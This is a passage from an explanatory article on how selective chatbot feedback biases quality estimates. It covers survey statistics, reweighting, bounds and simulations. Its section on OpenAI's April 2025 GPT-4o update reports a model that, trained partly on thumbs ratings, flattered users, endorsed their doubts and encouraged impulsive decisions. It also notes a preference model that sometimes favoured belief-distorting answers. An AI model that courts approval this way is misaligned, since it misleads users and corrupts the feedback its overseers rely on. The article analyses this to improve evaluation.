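More ratings make the developer more confident without correcting the error. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In the example with 25 points of error, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 76% for 10,000 ratings and is ten times narrower for a million. Both intervals are centred on 75%, far from the true value of 50%.

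The developer also cannot find the correlation by studying the ratings more closely, because everyone in the sample gave a rating, and so the sample has no information about how raters differ from other users. Pollsters can find it after an election by comparing their estimates with the result. A chatbot company has no such result to compare against, so it has to learn about the users who don't give ratings in some other way.

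The identity also applies to objections. If *Y* is 1 for a wrong answer and *R* is 1 for a disputed one, the error is the share of disputed answers that are wrong minus the share of all answers that are wrong. With an error rate of 5% and Huang's first pair of rates, that difference is 1.1 percentage points and the correlation is about 0.025. A developer who uses objections to find wrong answers wants this correlation to be as high as possible, because then most disputed answers are wrong, but a higher correlation also makes the disputed answers less representative of the rest.

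### The vaccine surveys

COVID-19 vaccination provided an unusually good test of Meng's argument. In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of the surveys with the CDC's figures in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

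| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 per week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

By the end of May, the Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70%, while the CDC's figure was 53% (Harvard, 2021). The survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April its estimate, based on a quarter of a million responses a week, was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey had the widest intervals, and they contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

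The Axios–Ipsos survey recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access. Other small surveys did worse, and two of the three others that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the CDC's figure. The Axios–Ipsos survey's advantage was therefore its careful recruitment, and a company would gain nothing by simply collecting fewer ratings.

In March 2021, the big surveys also ranked the states very differently from the CDC. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings), the Facebook survey's agreement with the CDC was 0.31 and the Census survey's was 0.26. By May, agreement had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, even though the surveys' overall estimates had become less accurate. A biased source can therefore get better at comparisons while getting worse at totals, so a developer can't judge its accuracy on one from its accuracy on the other.

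The errors also distorted the trend. They were only a few points in January and grew through the spring, so the two big surveys made vaccination appear to rise faster than it did. Bradley and colleagues point out that the correlation between responding and the outcome can shift when the outcome changes, even if the response mechanism stays the same. For instance, if people who are eager to get vaccinated are also eager to fill in surveys, this will hardly affect the results in January, when few of them can get a dose. A chatbot's ratings could drift in the same way after an update that affects some users more than others.

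The survey organisers tried to correct for age and sex, and in the Census survey also for education and race, but large errors remained. The CDC's figures may also be slightly off, but even if they were wrong by 5%, the Facebook survey's error in May would still be between 14 and 20 points.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a published reply to the study, objects that Meng's framework doesn't account for sources of survey error other than sampling bias, and that it can't determine whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first objection has some merit. Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, so it also reflects mistakes such as misread questions, and they acknowledge that this means it is not strictly a correlation. A correlation calculated from thumbs ratings would have the same problem, because a user may click thumbs-down on a correct answer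 that took too long. The correlation alone may not show whether a survey can track trends, but the comparison with the CDC shows that these two surveys tracked this trend badly.

Chatbot ratings are probably a harder case than either survey, because they come only from users who choose to click a thumbs button. Facebook and the Census Bureau at least chose at random whom to invite from the people they could reach.

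### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

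OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

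The ratings were only one possible cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI published no figures on how many users had rated answers or how they differed from the rest, so readers can't tell from its account how much of the problem came from selection. Even if every user had rated answers, many might have preferred the flattering ones.

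Selection probably made it worse, though. People rate an answer when they read it, before they know the consequences of following it, and few come back to change a thumbs-up. At Huang's rates, replacing a correct challenge with a wrong endorsement also cuts the chance of an objection by more than a third. A system that learns from such reactions can easily improve its score by agreeing.

Adding more automated judgment doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, a program that companies train to predict which answers people prefer and then use to score other models. This one was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes chose the answer with greater potential to distort a user's beliefs or decisions. That is perhaps unsurprising if it was trained on the preferences of people who liked such answers.

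OpenAI's checks before the release had some of the same weakness as its training. The update did well on the standard tests of the model's behavior, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The reactions were positive. Its usual measures for such trials include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, a model that has learned to be agreeable will do well when users rate it again.

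Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They were few, and several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable results from users instead, which it later called the wrong decision. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

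In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model because of qualitative warnings, even when trials with users looked good. Holding back models on this basis is the most relevant change, since it stops favorable ratings from overruling other evidence. OpenAI also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. This would produce more comments, but the volunteers are likely to differ from other users in much the same ways as people who click to rate answers.

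By August, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company had changed how it used feedback, though it didn't explain how. It was also working on measuring ChatGPT's long-term usefulness, and looked at whether people returned each day, week or month. Ratings miss users who leave silently, whereas the count of returning users falls when they go. But people may also return because the assistant flatters them, so this measure could still reward flattery, though more slowly.

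User feedback has continued to shape the model's personality. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an announcement that the company was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people found it too formal. OpenAI said users would notice small touches such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Those tests are an improvement on April, when it had none, but they don't show whether a warmer model affects how often users catch its mistakes. If GPT-5's new manner had even part of the effect that Yazan and colleagues found for a warm chatbot, it would have reduced the number of objections without making any answer more accurate.

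## Reweighting objections by who the users are and what they ask

Pollsters also hear from some groups more than others. They correct for this by *reweighting*, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. AI companies can do the same with feedback. Reweighting can improve an estimate based on thumbs ratings, because users rate both good and bad answers. It helps much less with objections, because a user who doesn't object may still have received a wrong answer.

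### Post-stratification and inverse probability weighting

The simplest form of reweighting is *post-stratification*. To estimate how many conversations satisfied the user, a company sorts all its conversations into groups, for example by topic, language, or how long the user has had an account. It calculates the share of ratings in each group that are thumbs-up. Then it averages these shares, counting each group by its number of conversations instead of its number of ratings. If *N* is the number of conversations in a group and *y* is the share of its ratings that are thumbs-up, then:

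estimated satisfaction = (sum of *N* × *y* over all groups) ÷ (sum of *N* over all groups)

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations, and people who use it for coding rate their conversations six times as often as people who use it for writing:

| | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Ratings | 400 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up | 320 | 300 |
| Share of ratings that are thumbs-up | 80% | 50% |

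Without weighting, 620 of the 1,000 ratings are thumbs-up, or 62%. Post-stratification gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. The unweighted figure is lower because coding, with its 50% thumbs-up rate, supplies 60% of the ratings but only 20% of the conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this formula to chatbot ratings grouped by topic, since a company can count its conversations on each topic without knowing which answers were good.

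*Inverse probability weighting* weights each rating by one divided by the probability that a conversation of its kind gets rated. One in 200 writing conversations is rated, so each of those ratings counts 200 times. About one in 33 coding conversations is rated, so each of those ratings counts about 33 times. The 320 thumbs-up ratings for writing and 300 for coding then represent 320 × 200 + 300 × 33.3 ≈ 74,000 of the 100,000 conversations, which is again 74%.

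The two methods agree here because they use the same two groups. Inverse probability weighting is more flexible because a company can train a model to predict the probability of a rating from many characteristics at once, including ones like account age that don't fall into natural groups.

That model needs data on people who didn't respond. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) explains this requirement for companies that simulate their customers with language models and correct the results with a survey of real ones. The method works only if the company has a record of everyone it invited, including those who never answered. A company that surveys people from its own list of 10,000 customers can compare those who answered with those who didn't. If it instead buys a ready-made panel of 200 people with no record of who declined, it can't make this correction,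 even if the answers are identical.

Chatbot companies usually have an advantage here, because their logs include the conversations nobody rated. But they also need to record which users could give a rating. If an app shows the thumbs buttons only on computers, a missing rating from a phone user doesn't mean that the user chose not to give one.

### Small groups and the Xbox polls

Narrower groups make it more plausible that the people who give ratings resemble the people in their group who don't, but they also leave fewer ratings in each group. Sorting conversations by 20 topics, ten languages and four levels of experience produces 800 groups, so 1,000 ratings would average 1.25 per group.

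*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* deals with this by estimating all the groups together. In a simple version, the model for a chatbot would be:

log-odds of a thumbs-up = baseline + topic effect + language effect + experience effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a thumbs-up to the probability of a thumbs-down. The regression keeps each effect close to zero unless the ratings provide good evidence that it is large. The estimate for Portuguese-speaking beginners with tax questions therefore draws on ratings from other Portuguese speakers, other beginners and other people with tax questions. The company then averages the groups' estimates, weighting each group by its number of conversations, as before.

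This steadies the estimates for small groups roughly as if each group had some extra ratings, say 20, that matched the estimate from similar groups. If that estimate is 70%, 14 of the 20 are thumbs-up. A group with only two ratings, both thumbs-down, then gets an estimate of 14 ÷ 22, or 64%, instead of 0%. A group with 200 ratings, 80 of them thumbs-up, gets 94 ÷ 220, or 43%, which is close to its own 40%. The drawback is that a small group whose users really are unhappy will look more satisfied than it is.

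This method worked impressively well on a very unrepresentative sample in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). The study polled Xbox users during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election and collected 750,148 responses from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The unadjusted responses suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

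The researchers divided people into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, with about two people per group. They took the size of each group from exit polls at the previous election, so they could in principle have made the same estimates before the result was known. On the day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points off. Across the states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points. Their estimate for women aged 65 and over, a group that seems hard to reach through a game console, was within a point of the exit poll.

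### When weighting leaves a large error

Weighting worked much less well in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study. Pew commissioned more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that survey volunteers online, and compared the answers with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. Weighting by age, sex, education, race and region reduced the average error only from 8.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

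The researchers then added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians. The best combination of methods reduced the average error to 6 points. The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method, and samples of 8,000 were hardly more accurate than samples of 2,000.

The samples were most inaccurate on how involved people were in public life. Before weighting, they were off by 32 points on voting in the 2014 midterms and 29 points on volunteering. People who volunteer for online samples evidently take part in other things more than most people do, and two people of the same age, sex and education can differ greatly in how much they take part.

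The result slightly understates what demographic weighting can do, because the companies had already balanced their samples by demographic group, which left less for the weights to correct. The study also didn't test multilevel regression with post-stratification. But the difference from the Xbox polls probably comes more from what people were asked. Party and previous vote predict someone's next vote very well, while age and education are much weaker predictors of whether someone volunteers.

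Pollsters can miss people even when they have good political variables. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), found that polls were more accurate in 2024 than in the two previous presidential elections but overstated the Democrats' margin for the third time in a row, by 2.7 points. In areas that lean Republican, the polls underrepresented Republicans relative to Democrats who lived there, so giving those areas more weight would not correct the problem.

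Chatbot ratings probably resemble Pew's volunteer surveys more than the Xbox polls. Companies can easily adjust for topic and language, but a user's habit of giving opinions may have more influence on whether they rate an answer. The closest equivalent a company has to a previous vote is how often a user has rated answers before and whether those ratings were positive or negative.

### Two conditions and the cost of large weights

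*Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) calls post-stratification "no silver bullet", because it requires accurate group sizes and a representative sample within each group. The second requirement means that selection must be ignorable within groups. In the writing and coding example, people who rate their writing conversations must be as satisfied with them as people who don't.

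Suppose instead that satisfied users in the writing group are twice as likely to give a rating as dissatisfied ones. Then only two thirds of the group's conversations satisfied the user, even though 80% of its ratings are thumbs-up. If the coding figure is right, true satisfaction across all conversations is about 63%. The unweighted estimate of 62% was close only because two errors nearly cancelled out: too many ratings came from dissatisfied coders, and too many of the writing ratings came from satisfied users. Post-stratification corrected only the first error, which moved the estimate to 74%.

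Reweighting also requires *positivity*, which means that every group has some chance of appearing in the sample. A weight multiplies the ratings or objections a group has supplied, so if the group has supplied none, the result is zero at any weight. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) therefore describes empty groups as uncorrectable.

More data will eventually fill a group that is empty by chance, but not one that is empty because its users can't give ratings, such as the users of a voice app with no way to rate answers. Suppose the app has 10% of all conversations, and the estimate for the other 90% is 74%. Overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 66.6%, if the app satisfies nobody, to 76.6%, if it satisfies everybody. A multilevel regression would give a single figure for the app, but only by assuming that its users resemble people who use other products.

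Groups that seldom respond cause a milder problem. Their few ratings get large weights, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of people. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts a weighted sample into an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

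In the example, the 400 writing ratings each have a weight of 200, and the 600 coding ratings each have a weight of 33.3. The formula gives an effective sample size of 600, compared with the 1,000 ratings the company collected. If the writing group had supplied only 40 ratings, each would have a weight of 2,000, and the effective sample size would be 62 out of 640. Tigre and Souto advise caution when the effective sample size is between 1% and 10% of the original sample, and advise against using the estimate when it is below 1%.

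Reweighting loses precision mostly when some groups have too few responses. Hadfield and Konya point out that too many responses from one group waste data but do little harm, whereas with too few, reweighting amplifies the noise in the responses that group did give.

A large effective sample size doesn't show that an estimate is good. If the writing group had supplied no ratings, the 600 coding ratings would all have equal weights and the formula would give an effective sample size of 600, ten times what it gives with 40 writing ratings. *balance* (2023), a description of a software package for weighting surveys, also notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. The formula measures only precision, whereas the figure of fewer than ten people that Bradley and colleagues calculated for the Facebook vaccine survey also accounted for bias.

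Another standard check works badly when feedback is rare. The *R-indicator*, which *weightflow* (2026) describes for a similar package, is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of people's response probabilities. Values near 1 are supposed to indicate a representative response. In the example, the probabilities are 0.5% for writing and 3% for coding, so the R-indicator is 0.98. One group is six times as likely to respond as the other, and the value looks excellent only because so few people respond that the standard deviation is small.

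### Ratings have two answers, but objections have one

When users can give a thumbs-up, the company can compare the number of satisfied raters in a group with the number of dissatisfied ones. It can't make the same comparison with objections, because users who don't object may be silent for several reasons.

Post-stratifying objections by traffic therefore only reproduces the raw objection rate. Users of the assistant that answered 10,000 questions about coding and 10,000 about medication objected to 6.8% of the coding answers and 1.6% of the medication answers. Weighting the two subjects by their equal shares of traffic gives an average of 4.2%. The company already had that figure from its raw count of 840 objections to 20,000 answers, and it is about half the true error rate of 8%.

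To get from objections to errors, the company needs the hit rate *a* and the false objection rate *b* for each subject. The share of answers that draw an objection, *r*, is *ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*. Solving this for the error rate gives:

*e* = (*r* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

For coding, *a* was 50% and *b* was 5%, so *e* = (0.068 − 0.05) ÷ (0.50 − 0.05) = 4%. For medication, *a* was 6% and *b* was 1%, so *e* = (0.016 − 0.01) ÷ (0.06 − 0.01) = 12%. Both values of *e* are correct, but only because the example supplied *a* and *b*.

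When users rarely report errors, small mistakes in these numbers can greatly change the estimated error rate. If the company thought *b* for medication was 1.5% instead of 1%, it would estimate that 2% of the answers were wrong. If it thought *b* was 0.5%, it would estimate 20%. The company can't tell which value is right from a log of objections.

Reweighting objections is still useful for comparisons over time. In an earlier example, half of a service's most critical users left and the share of conversations with an objection fell from 4.8% to 3.5%. If the company had grouped users by how often they objected in the past, it could have calculated December's rate using January's mix of users. The result would have been 4.8% again, showing that the departures caused the fall.

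### Positive-unlabelled learning

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name *positive-unlabelled learning*. They have some examples known to belong to a category (the positives) and many others that may or may not belong to it. Medical records are a typical case because they list diagnosed diseases but not missed ones. For a chatbot, the positives are wrong answers, and users label some of them by objecting.

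Suppose for now that users never object to correct answers. The share of answers that users object to is then *e* × *a*, where *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *a* is the share of wrong answers that users object to. If users object to 2% of answers, perhaps 4% are wrong and users object to half of them, or perhaps 20% are wrong and users object to a tenth of them. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that the data can't distinguish between such possibilities without further assumptions.

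Most methods in the field assume that every positive is equally likely to be labeled. If every wrong answer were equally likely to draw an objection, the subjects with the highest objection rates would also have the highest error rates, though the company wouldn't know how high those error rates were. The objection rate in a single subject where every answer was wrong would then give the company the hit rate for all the others.

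For example, a company could look at answers containing code that crashed when the user ran it. If users objected to 60% of these answers, and the hit rate was the same for all errors, an overall objection rate of 3% would mean that 5% of answers were wrong. But crashes are unusually easy to notice, so the hit rate for other errors is probably lower and the true error rate is probably above 5%.

Bekker and Davis also describe a weaker assumption, that the more clearly positive an example is, the more likely it is to be labeled. For example, patients with obvious symptoms are more likely to get a diagnosis. This assumption is enough to rank subjects correctly, but the medication example violates it too. The medication answers are more likely to be wrong than the coding answers, yet users are less likely to report the errors.

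Some methods let the chance that an example is labeled vary with its recorded characteristics. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, found that allowing for this improved their classifiers even when they didn't know how the labels had been selected. This is encouraging for a company that wants to find more wrong answers like the ones users have reported. The company still has to make assumptions about how users choose what to report, and it can't test those assumptions using the objections alone.

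Users sometimes object to correct answers, which adds another unknown. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) presents a method for data in which some of the labels are mistaken. The method assumes that the labelled positives resemble positives in general. For a chatbot, this means assuming that the errors users report resemble the errors they miss, which selection makes doubtful.

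Positive feedback that users give without clicking a rating has the same gap. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying an answer. Users often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. A company that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would conclude that its chatbot was bad at conversation. The paper points out that standard positive-unlabelled methods often assume unbiased labels, while standard corrections for bias require both positive and negative labels.

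### What a company can adjust for

An AI company can determine the language and topic of a conversation, the account's age and subscription type, the device, and how often the user has clicked or objected before. Anthropic and OpenAI have published analyses broken down by several of these. But logs rarely record the traits that seem to matter more for who catches errors, such as how much users trust the AI and whether they have time to check its answers.

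The most useful variables for reweighting predict both whether someone responds and what they would say. A user's device may strongly affect whether they give a rating, but adjusting for it won't change the estimate if phone and computer users are equally satisfied. Users' behavior after an answer can be more informative. Someone who copies the answer and leaves is probably more satisfied than someone who asks the same question three times, so a company could compare people who gave ratings with people who behaved the same way but gave none.

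Companies can also guess missing characteristics, as OpenAI does when it infers gender from first names. But a wrong guess puts the user in the wrong group.

### Whose experience the weights should represent

Analysts have to choose what the weighted results should represent, because the data don't determine it. In the earlier service with 100 users and 1,000 conversations, five users held half of the conversations. Suppose 90% of their conversations satisfy them, compared with 60% for everyone else. Satisfaction is then 75% for a typical conversation, counting each conversation equally, but 61.5% for a typical user, counting each user equally.

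A company could also give extra weight to conversations where a mistake would do more harm, such as those about medication, though it would then have to decide how much worse one mistake is than another.

Hadfield and Konya make a similar point about surveys described as globally representative. Their index is 1 minus the share of the sample that would have to move to another group for the sample's make-up to match the population's. It counts every person equally, but they acknowledge that a survey on AI governance might reasonably give more weight to countries with greater AI capabilities.

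They applied it to Global Dialogues, a survey about AI that reaches about 1,000 people at a time in 50 to 70 countries. Whether a sample counts as representative depends on which characteristics one compares. Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for the combination of country, gender and age. Even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 would score just 0.79 on that combination, because there are more groups than people.

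Some people affected by a chatbot's answers never use it. For example, a landlord may ask a chatbot to assess applications for a flat and be pleased with an assessment that wrongly rejects a good applicant. The applicant has no conversation in the log and cannot press a feedback button. Giving more weight to dissatisfied landlords would not represent the applicant's experience, so the chatbot company would have to find the applicants and ask them.

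## When silence depends on the error itself

Weighting by topic can't correct the ratings if, within each topic, users are more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. In the earlier example, 80% of the ratings for writing and 50% of those for coding were thumbs-up. If users in both groups were three times as likely to rate a conversation that disappointed them as one that satisfied them, the true shares of satisfied users would be 92% and 75%, or 89% overall, but weighting by topic gives 74%. Narrower topics wouldn't help, because dissatisfied users would still be overrepresented in each one.

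### How the same ratings fit very different products

Let *q* be the share of conversations that satisfied the user, and *r* the probability that a satisfied user gives a rating. Dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to give one, so their probability is *kr*. If everyone rates honestly, thumbs-up appear in *qr* of all conversations and thumbs-down in (1 − *q*)*kr*. The share of ratings that are positive is then:

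*p* = *qr* ÷ (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*kr*) = *q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)*k*)

Because *r* cancels out, *p* is the same whether 1% or 10% of satisfied users respond. Rearranging the formula gives the true quality for any assumed value of *k*:

*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) = *k* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

| *k* | True quality if 26% of ratings are positive | True quality if 75% of ratings are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 50% |
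| 1 | 26% | 75% |
| 3 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 64% | 94% |
| 10 | 78% | 97% |

A product with 26% positive ratings may succeed a quarter of the time or more than three quarters of the time. The company can't determine which by counting the silent conversations, because that gives it only two numbers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down per conversation, which depend on three unknowns (*q*, *r* and *k*).

*k* may not even be above 1. About three quarters of the ratings that Claude's users gave in late 2024 were positive, which could mean that most users were satisfied or that satisfied users were more likely to leave a rating. If a company with 75% positive ratings assumed that *k* was 3 when it was really 1/3, it would estimate quality at 90% instead of 50%, a larger error than if it had left the ratings uncorrected.

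### The Cisco simulation

In May 2026, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested how well several methods handle this problem. They took 20,000 chatbot answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, and 62.5% of the answers met that standard.

They then hid the scores and simulated the users. Each topic had its own response rate for satisfied users, drawn at random between 2% and 12%, and its own value of *k*, between 1 and 10. Everyone who responded pressed the correct button. About 17% of the answers received a rating, more than the 0.5% to 5% the researchers give for real products.

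| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that are positive | 26.2% | |
| Inverse probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
| Bayesian model that assumes *k* = 1 | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Bayesian model with one unknown *k* for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Bayesian model with a separate *k* per topic and vague assumptions | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
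| Same model with specific assumptions about response rates | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Weighting by topic removed about a third of the error, but it could do nothing about the surplus of dissatisfied users within each topic.

The most accurate model assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. Both figures were *priors*, rough starting guesses that allowed for other values. The model's interval contained the true quality but was 34 percentage points wide. The two narrowest intervals in the table each missed the true quality by more than 20 points.

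The researchers couldn't tell from the ratings which model to trust. When they tested how well each model predicted data left out of the fit, the best model practically tied with the model with *k* fixed at 1, although the two models' quality estimates were 18 points apart.

They also varied the largest value that *k* could take. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

| Largest *k* | No correction | Weighting by topic | Model with specific assumptions |
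|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When satisfaction had no effect on who responded, weighting by topic was almost exact. The model with specific assumptions did worse than no correction because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist. That model did best in the two middle rows, where the typical *k* was about 1.7 and 3.2, on either side of the assumed 2.5.

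Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the main simulation 50 times with new response rates, and the model's interval contained the true quality every time. But the intervals were typically 40 points wide and the response rates always came from the same simulator, which makes the result less reassuring. The topic software also couldn't place 9,768 of the 20,000 answers in any of its 18 topics, so the researchers dropped them. A company that did the same would leave out its most unusual requests, which may well be the ones its chatbot handles worst.

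### Whether a dashboard reveals the response rates

A company's feedback dashboard shows how many conversations received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It doesn't show what share of satisfied users responded, because nobody knows how many users were satisfied. This is a problem for Morandi and Viswanathan's claim that a company can set both assumptions from its dashboard without checking any answers.

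The researchers acknowledge this and propose a shortcut for this step by assuming that quality is about 50%. The response rate of satisfied users, *r*, is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and *k* is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. In their example, 5% of conversations receive a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, so *r* is 10% and *k* is 2.

One third of the ratings are positive, so *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 0.5. Multiplying that by the shortcut's *k* of 2 gives 1, so *q* is 50%. The shortcut gives 50% for every product because it sets *k* to (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, which cancels the ratings out of the formula. The full model's estimates can move away from its starting assumptions, but the ratings do little to distinguish between combinations of *q*, *r* and *k* that fit equally well.

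Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the shortcut does little harm if the true quality is between 30% and 70%, because the model allows for a wide enough range of response rates. But the 30% to 70% range is itself an assumption about the quality being estimated. They mention a real product with 34% positive ratings and an estimated true quality of 83%, well outside that range. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

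They also cite industry surveys that find between 1.5 and 6 negative responses for every positive one. Claude's ratings are mostly positive, which is well outside that range, so a company can't safely assume that its product will have the same ratio as others.

The assumptions also suited the simulation unusually well. Satisfied users in the simulation responded at rates from 2% to 12%, with an average of 7%, and the model's assumption for that rate was also centred on 7%. About 4.4% of the answers received a thumbs-up, and dividing that by 7% gives a quality of 62%, almost exactly the true value, without any Bayesian model. The assumption that *k* is 2.5 gives 47% on its own, and the model's estimate of 54.8% lies between the two. If the researchers had centred the response rate on 10%, the same division would have given 44%. They say they calibrated the 7% for this simulator, but a real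 company would have no simulator settings to look up.

### Bounds without assumptions

A company can use its ratings to set limits on the overall share of bad conversations without guessing *k*. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how to do this by considering the extreme possibilities for the missing cases. Suppose users rate 1% of conversations and 40% of those ratings are bad, so the bad ratings make up 0.4% of all conversations. The overall bad share could then be anywhere from 0.4%, if every unrated conversation was good, to 99.4%, if every unrated conversation was bad.

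In general, if *f* is the share of conversations with a rating and *d* is the share of those ratings that are bad, then:

*f* × *d* ≤ overall bad share ≤ *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*)

The distance between the limits is 1 − *f*, the share of conversations without a rating. A company with a hundred times as many users would get the same range if 1% of conversations still received a rating. The range is even wider for objections, which are compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100% because users can object to correct answers.

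The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but Cochran later decided the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. Manski thinks analysts should report them anyway. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are harder to believe. Starting without any lets readers see how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from each assumption.

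For example, if 40% of the ratings a company receives are bad, and it is confident that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to respond as satisfied ones, then at most 40% of all users are dissatisfied. If it is also confident that dissatisfied users are no more than five times as likely to respond, then at least 12% are dissatisfied. The range of 12% to 40% is useful, and anyone who doubts it can challenge either of these two assumptions.

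Manski and Molinari (2020) used this approach in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested by April 6, 2020, so test results alone left the infection rate almost entirely unknown. Because testing went mainly to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person, Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Using this assumption and allowing for false negatives, they bounded the infection rate in Illinois between 0.1% and 51.7%.

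They knew the direction of the selection because they knew the rules for who got tested. No such rules determine who rates a chatbot's answers. If satisfied users respond more often, the share of bad answers in the example is between 40% and 99.4%, which overlaps with the other range only at 40%.

Some silence has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows that separating out such cases narrows the bounds. In its example, a survey of HIV in Malawi, some results were missing only because data collectors were careless. If a chatbot company knew that a fault had hidden the rating buttons in a random half of conversations, it could ignore that half, which would raise the share of conversations with a rating from 1% to 2%. The range would shrink only from 99 points to 98, because nearly all the remaining users saw the buttons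 and didn't click.

### Ratings of randomly assigned songs

Asking people to rate items they didn't choose can reveal how their opinions affect what they rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) used this method with users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. LaunchCast users could rate any song from one to five as it played. In 2006, the researchers asked volunteers to each rate ten songs chosen at random from a set of 1,000. They compared these ratings with the ones 5,400 of the volunteers had already given in normal use.

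High ratings were many times less common among the random songs because people had been much more likely to rate songs they loved. They hadn't become harsher, since when the same person had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed. About 65% of the users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

The random ratings made it possible to estimate these response rates. For each score, the researchers took the share of all user-and-song pairs in which the user had chosen to give that score, and divided it by the share of random ratings with that score. The probability that a song had a rating was:

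| User's opinion of the song | Probability of a rating |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
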